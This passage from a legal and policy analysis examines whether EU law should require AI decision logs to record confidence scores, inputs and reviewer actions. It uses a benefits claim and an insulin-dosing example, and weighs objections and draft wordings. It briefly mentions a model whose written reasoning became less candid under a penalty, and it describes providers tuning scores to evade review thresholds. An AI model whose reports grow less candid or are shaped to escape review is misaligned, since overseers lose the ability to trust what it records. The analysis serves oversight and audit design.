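The ordinary log entry for claim 48213 fails this test because it leaves out the evidence. Even the fuller entry doesn't show how the system calculated the 0.62 score, when anyone last tested the system's calibration, or whether officer 17 saw the score. Its only time field records when the system ran, so a benefits auditor from another agency couldn't tell when the officer reviewed the output.

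Several other rules in AS 1215 would improve an AI log:

- **Contradictory evidence:** The file must include information that conflicts with the auditor's final conclusion on a significant issue. A housing file would then have to keep a phone note saying that the claimant had lost her job, even though the agency refused her claim.
- **Spoken explanations:** An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive evidence by itself. If officer 17 said six months later that they always checked the confidence figure, that would not make up for a missing record.
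- **Later changes:** Once the file is complete, which must be within 14 days of the audit report's release, nobody may delete anything. People may add material if they record the date, their name and the reason.
- **Retention:** The auditor must keep the file for seven years.
- **Items inspected:** The file must identify the documents the auditor examined. For a regular sample, a description such as "every 40th invoice, starting with number 452" is enough. Somebody auditing housing claims could record their own sample in the same way, which would let another auditor repeat the check.

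The amount of detail depends on the risk of error and how much judgement the work involved. By the same reasoning, a doubtful refusal needs a fuller record than a routine approval.

The test doesn't specify which fields an engineer should build, but an agency can try it cheaply before settling on a format. It could give 20 log entries to an outside benefits auditor and ask them to explain what the system received, what confidence it assigned to its output, and what the officer did about any doubt. If the auditor has to phone the agency to answer, the log is missing a field.

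## What are the objections to a recording duty, and could its wording meet them?

The main objections to a duty to record epistemic status are that confidence figures look more exact than they are, that companies will avoid or manipulate them, that staff will rely on them too much, and that the records threaten privacy, cost money and expose trade secrets. Most of these objections apply more to recording confidence than to recording a list of inputs. Careful wording could meet many of them for a classifier such as the housing system, but fewer for a language model.

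### Who wants a duty, and who wants lighter rules

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) make the most direct case for logging confidence under the AI Act in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*. They reviewed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and concluded, for Article 12, that systems should log the confidence of each prediction so that people can evaluate it. They also want developers to build uncertainty estimates into general-purpose models. Their argument shows that such estimates would help companies comply, but not that the Act requires them. They accept that the estimates are not guaranteed to be good, especially when new cases differ from the training data.

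*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) starts from the Act's accuracy rules instead. Annex IV requires documentation of accuracy for "specific persons" as well as for groups. Frohnapfel argues that providers should therefore tell deployers when equally good models disagree about an individual, because the output for that person is then partly arbitrary. That information would have been useful for claim 48213. However, a provider writes the documentation before anyone uses the system, so the provider could explain how to detect disagreement but not list the claimants affected.

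*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the Act more narrowly and finds that none of the three purposes in Article 12 requires a record of what each component contributed to an output.

Few people seem to have argued publicly against logging confidence itself. The nearest argument comes from a European Parliament debate about liability in October 2026. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. The same reasoning would favour seeing how Article 12 works before adding fields to the logs it requires.

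There is also a practical case for documenting only the system as a whole. Nobody can judge calibration from a single output, so a provider could test it once for each version and publish the results. This would cost little and add no personal data to the log. But the published results would not show which claimants had received the doubtful outputs.

### False precision

A log that records confidence to two decimal places implies a difference between 0.62 and 0.64 that hardly anyone could verify. An auditor would have to re-examine about 4,500 claims to distinguish a true accuracy of 62% from a stated 64%, assuming the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size calculations.

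Language models' confidence figures can be misleading, even for comparing models that differ widely in accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models newly generated reasoning problems. All five overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% and 60%. Their average confidence was very similar, although some were much more accurate than others. An official comparing the confidence figures in two vendors' logs could easily conclude that a weak model was as reliable as a strong one.

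*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, cites research in which comparisons of confidence changed with the measurement protocol even though the answers stayed the same. This is another reason to log how confidence was measured.

Replacing the figure with a band, such as "below 0.70", removes the unjustified decimals but doesn't correct inflated confidence, since an overconfident model will put nearly everything in the top band. It also makes calibration harder to test. A better solution is to log the exact figure for auditors, show other readers the band, and attach the latest test result for outputs in that band.

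### Evidence that a court could use

Suppose an insulin-dosing system recommends a dose with a confidence of 0.55 and shows no warning, and the patient is seriously injured. A log entry recording that score would help the patient's lawyer argue that the system was unsafe. If the system had never calculated a score, there would be none to log, so the company has a reason not to calculate one.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) affects this incentive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the company was careless. National parliaments have to write these rules into their own law. Germany's was due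 to vote on its bill on 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

Two parts of the directive help a claimant who can't see inside the product. Under the first, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, this includes documents that the company must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court might therefore order a list of all doses with a confidence below 0.60.

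The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log information about its operation that the law requires.
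- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely to be true. According to the recitals, she need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

The company's position in court would depend on what it had recorded and what the law required.

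| What the company did | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Logged 0.55 and gave no warning | It must disclose the entry, which supports the claim of a defect |
| Logged 0.55 but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| Never calculated a score, and no law required one | It has no score to disclose, though the patient may benefit from the presumption about complexity |
| Had no means of logging a score, although a safety law required it | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of damage |

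On a narrow reading of Article 12, a company without scores is in the third row, where its position is more comfortable than in the first. A recording duty would move the company to the fourth row only if the duty required it to calculate a score as well as log any that existed. Even then, the AI Act's logging rule does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Good logs can also protect a company. If the entry showed a confidence of 0.98, correct glucose readings and a recent calibration test, it would help the company rebut a presumption of defect. Displaying a low confidence figure would protect companies less than they may expect, because the recitals state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A nurse ignoring the warning would not reduce the company's liability for a defect either.

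Deleting logs early is risky for the same reason. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right usually expires after ten years. A company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum would lose entries that could clear it as well as entries that could harm it.

The housing claimant could not use this directive to recover unpaid benefit. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. She would have to appeal or rely on other national law.

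The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring claims based on fault, partly by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) records that the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. In the October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. If a new law covered financial loss, companies that sell benefit systems would have much the same reason to avoid scores as the maker of the insulin system.

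### Gaming

A company that has to log confidence can still choose figures that suit it. The housing system's provider could adjust the system to score doubtful refusals at 0.71, so that they avoid the senior officer's review required below 0.70. The agency would save on reviews, and the log would look better.

An auditor with correct answers can catch this with fairly little work. Suppose claims that used to score 0.62 now score 0.71 but are right only half the time. By the same sample-size formula as before, an auditor needs 131 claims to show that 0.62 is too high, but only 39 to show that 0.71 is. Raising the scores widens the gap between score and accuracy, which makes it easier to detect as long as the adjusted claims make up most of those just above the threshold. If they are a small minority there, the auditor needs a larger sample or a comparison with the previous version's scores.

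A provider could instead hedge everything, attaching a confidence of 0.60 to every output so that nobody could accuse it of overconfidence. If the system were right 95% of the time, re-examining a dozen claims would usually expose the mismatch. The agency would probably object sooner, because every claim would go to a senior officer.

Labels are easier to game than numbers. A provider could mark every sentence in a refusal letter as "inferred", including plain copies of the income record, and no single label would look absurd. An auditor would need a definition of each label and a sample of sentences to check against it. A provider could also list a claimant's whole file as the source of an output. A rule could prevent this by requiring the software to log only the items it passed to the model.

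Penalties for low scores would encourage all of these tricks, much as Google's accidental penalty made a model's written reasoning less candid. A regulator would therefore do better to penalise false or missing entries.

### People who rely too much on a displayed score

Experiments on displaying an AI's confidence have had mixed results. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

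| Average stated confidence | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 percentage points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. That group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the group with accurate confidence figures. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the figures were too high or too low and gave them feedback on practice questions. 74% recognised the overconfidence, but they also lost trust in the AI's suggestions, and their final results were no better. Telling officers that a figure is unreliable is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it.

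Sun and colleagues tested how language models' own confidence figures affect people. Participants answered yes-or-no questions and could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy further, but participants' overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw the answer alone.

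More detailed scores don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were wrong half the time. A single score for each answer did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step of the reasoning cut the share of questions on which people clicked a source link from 56% to 32%. Some people apparently used the scores instead of checking. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, perhaps because the model's scores were often too high.

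Low confidence scores can make people more cautious, but also slower. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that when the AI displayed low confidence, participants trusted it less, were less likely to agree with it and took longer to reach a diagnosis. The study also found a small drop in performance, which it attributed to people trusting confident outputs too readily.

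The best evidence for showing uncertainty comes from a preregistered randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). People were more accurate with conformal prediction sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. That comparison does not show that people do better with a set than with a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment of this kind.

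These results justify caution about what officers see, but they are a weak argument against recording. An agency could log the score of 0.62 for auditors and show officer 17 only "income record 24 months old", or send the claim to a senior officer without displaying a number. However, an appeals officer might reasonably ask why the agency had a low score and told nobody, and Article 14 would still require the provider to let overseers interpret the output. The log should therefore include what the officer saw.

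### Privacy and data minimisation

EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The liability directive leaves these rules unchanged. A score for claim 48213 relates to an identifiable woman, so it is personal data, and she could normally ask for a copy.

The score itself adds little to what the refusal already reveals. Recording the information an output was based on carries more risk. If the agency copied her income record into the log, it would have two copies to protect and eventually delete. Logging a language model's input could be riskier still, because the input might include a caseworker's notes about her health or family.

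A log can avoid most of this duplication by storing each document's identifier, version and date instead of its contents. An appeals officer could then find the document in the claim file, where the agency's existing access rules apply. A hash also helps, but hashing a single income figure without a key is unsafe, because somebody could hash every plausible income until one matched. The software should hash the whole document or use a secret key.

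An identifier is useless once the agency has deleted the document it points to, so the rule should set the same retention period for both, long enough for appeals and audits but no longer. Full records of every output would be much harder to justify than identifiers, particularly for outputs that nobody disputes.

### Cost and trade secrets

Storage is the smallest burden for a classifier. If the extra fields take 500 bytes per claim, a million claims need about half a gigabyte. Establishing the correct answers is a larger burden, since re-examining 250 claims at two hours each would take 500 hours, or nearly a third of one person's working year.

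Better uncertainty estimates can also require much more computing. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe two common methods: training several copies of a model, typically five, and measuring how much they disagree, or running one model 10 to 50 times with different parts randomly switched off. The computing required rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies or runs. Some other methods that use a single model add only about 10% more computing, but they work for fewer kinds of task.

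They also point out an awkward effect of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁴ for one model would use 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train five copies in order to measure uncertainty better. If regulators counted all five, the developer could exceed the threshold. This is an argument for changing how regulators count the calculations, or for accepting methods that need less computation, such as recalibrating a model's existing scores without retraining it.

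Trade secrets are a more limited problem. A score and a list of input documents reveal little about how a model works, though someone who can submit many cases and see the exact scores may be able to train a model that imitates it. Keeping the exact scores in a log that only auditors can read reduces that risk. In court, the liability directive lets judges protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to documents and hearings or releasing redacted versions.

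### Five possible wordings

A lawmaker or standards committee could word the duty in at least five ways:

1. **Calibration reports only:** The provider shall test the system's confidence figures for each version and publish the results by confidence band and type of case.
2. **Existing scores:** Where the provider or deployer uses a score as a measure of correctness, the system shall log it for each output, with the method and the latest calibration test.
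3. **Grade and kind of claim:** The system shall log one of three defined grades, or "not assessed", and shall mark each claim as observed, inferred or generated.
4. **Source identifiers:** The system shall log the identifier, version and date of every item it received for each output.
5. **Sample and incidents:** The deployer shall keep a complete record of a random 1% of outputs, and of every output that leads to an appeal, complaint or incident.

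The table gives a judgement of how serious each objection remains under each wording, first for a classifier and then for a language model. It assumes that officers do not see the exact scores.

| Objection | Calibration reports | Existing scores | Grade and kind | Source identifiers | Sample and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False precision | Low / medium | Medium / high | Low / medium | Low / low | Medium / high |
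| Avoidance for fear of liability | Medium / medium | High / high | Medium / medium | Low / low | Medium / medium |
| Gaming | Medium / high | Medium / high | High / high | Low / medium | Low / medium |
| Over-reliance | Low / low | Low / low | Medium / medium | Low / medium | Low / low |
| Privacy | Low / low | Low / low | Low / low | Low / medium | Medium / high |
| Cost and trade secrets | Medium / high | Low / low | Low / high | Low / medium | Medium / high |

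Calibration reports suit a classifier that handles similar cases for years, though they must break the results down by type of case. A language model would need a new report for each task and each version, and a vendor could choose easy tests.

Logging existing scores is the least burdensome way to give auditors something to test, but it is also the easiest duty to escape, because a company that stopped using scores would have nothing to log. The phrase "where applicable" in draft Annex 22 leaves a similar gap. A drafter could narrow the gap by requiring companies to record "none calculated" in the log and explain why in the documentation. The duty is also difficult to apply to language models, because their word probabilities do not measure truth.

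For a classifier, a coarse grade is a rounded score, so it makes the record easier to read but harder to audit. Labeling the kind of claim is more useful for a language model, which might mix copied and invented statements in a refusal letter. But someone has to label each statement, and if a second model does it, its mistakes enter the record too.

A duty to record source identifiers withstands the objections best. Every system has inputs, so a provider can't avoid the duty by leaving out a feature. A language model's list of sources would not cover what the model had learned in training, and a reader might still mistake the list for the model's reasons. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures the complete decision when several agents share the work, so the agents' logs would need a common case number.

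Keeping complete records for only a sample of outputs would preserve the detail an auditor will use. With a 1% sample, an agency that produces 100,000 outputs a year would keep complete records for 1,000. But if 5% of its outputs resemble claim 48213, the sample would include only about 50 of them, fewer than the 131 needed to test their calibration. The rule could require a 3% sample of low-confidence outputs, which would yield about 150. The software would have to select outputs in a way that neither the provider nor the officers could predict.

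The part about incidents is difficult to apply because nobody knows, when an output is produced, whether it will lead to one. The agency would have to keep enough to complete a record of every output until the appeal period ended, then delete the material for outputs that had not led to an incident. For a classifier, the inputs and the model version are usually enough, since a rerun will reproduce the score. A language model may answer differently the second time, or the vendor may have withdrawn it, so the agency would have to keep the full original text.

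### A specimen record

This record for claim 48213 combines existing scores with source identifiers and adds a label for the kind of claim.

| Field | Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and time of output | 48213; 3 March 2026, 10:42 | Entries added later |
| System | Version 4.1, standard settings | Reruns on the wrong version |
| Output and kind of claim | Not eligible; inferred | Readers mistaking an inference for a fact |
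| Score and method | 0.62; classifier score, not recalibrated | Comparisons between different methods |
| Latest calibration test | January 2026; 25 of 50 outputs in this band correct | False precision |
| Inputs supplied | Income record, version 2, last updated March 2024; household record, version 5, last updated January 2026; a hash of each | Privacy, because the log holds no copies |
| Expected inputs missing | Payslip from the past 12 months | Gaps that the score hides |
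| Shown to reviewer | Warning about the age of the income record; score not shown | Over-reliance, and later disputes about what the officer knew |
| Review | Officer 17, 10:51; refused; no reason entered | Approval without real review |
| Retention | Until the periods for appeal and audit end | Early deletion and indefinite storage |

The software can fill in everything except the officer's decision and reason. An appeals officer would see at once that half the test outputs in this band were wrong, that the agency had no recent payslip, and that officer 17 received a warning but gave no reason for going ahead.

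For a refusal letter written by a language model, the score field would probably read "none calculated". The input field would list the passages the model received, and the agency would also have to keep the letter itself. If the agency wanted to label claims by kind, it would have to label every statement in the letter.

### Which instrument could carry each wording

| Wording | Most suitable instrument | Reason |
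|---|---|---|
| Calibration reports | Bank guidance, or Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Both already concern performance in use |
| Existing scores | The European logging standard | Engineers need a defined field and format |
| Grade and kind of claim | A sector annex, such as the one for medicines | Inspectors in one field can agree on what each grade means |
| Source identifiers | The European logging standard, with support from Commission guidelines on Article 12 | The Act's list for face recognition already includes inputs |
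| Sample and incidents | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, or a sector annex | The right sample size and definition of an incident depend on the use |

These instruments differ in legal force. The current US bank guidance is not enforceable, so a bank could largely ignore a new passage on calibration. Commission guidance can explain what Article 12 or Article 72 requires but can't add duties to the Act. Inspectors can enforce a sector annex, but only in that sector.

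A logging standard would probably change the most systems, because providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. It would do less to remove the liability incentive, because harmonised standards are voluntary. A missing confidence field would not by itself breach a mandatory safety requirement, so the injured patient would still have to show that Article 12 required the field. Lawmakers would have to put the field in the Act or another binding law to make its absence a breach in itself.
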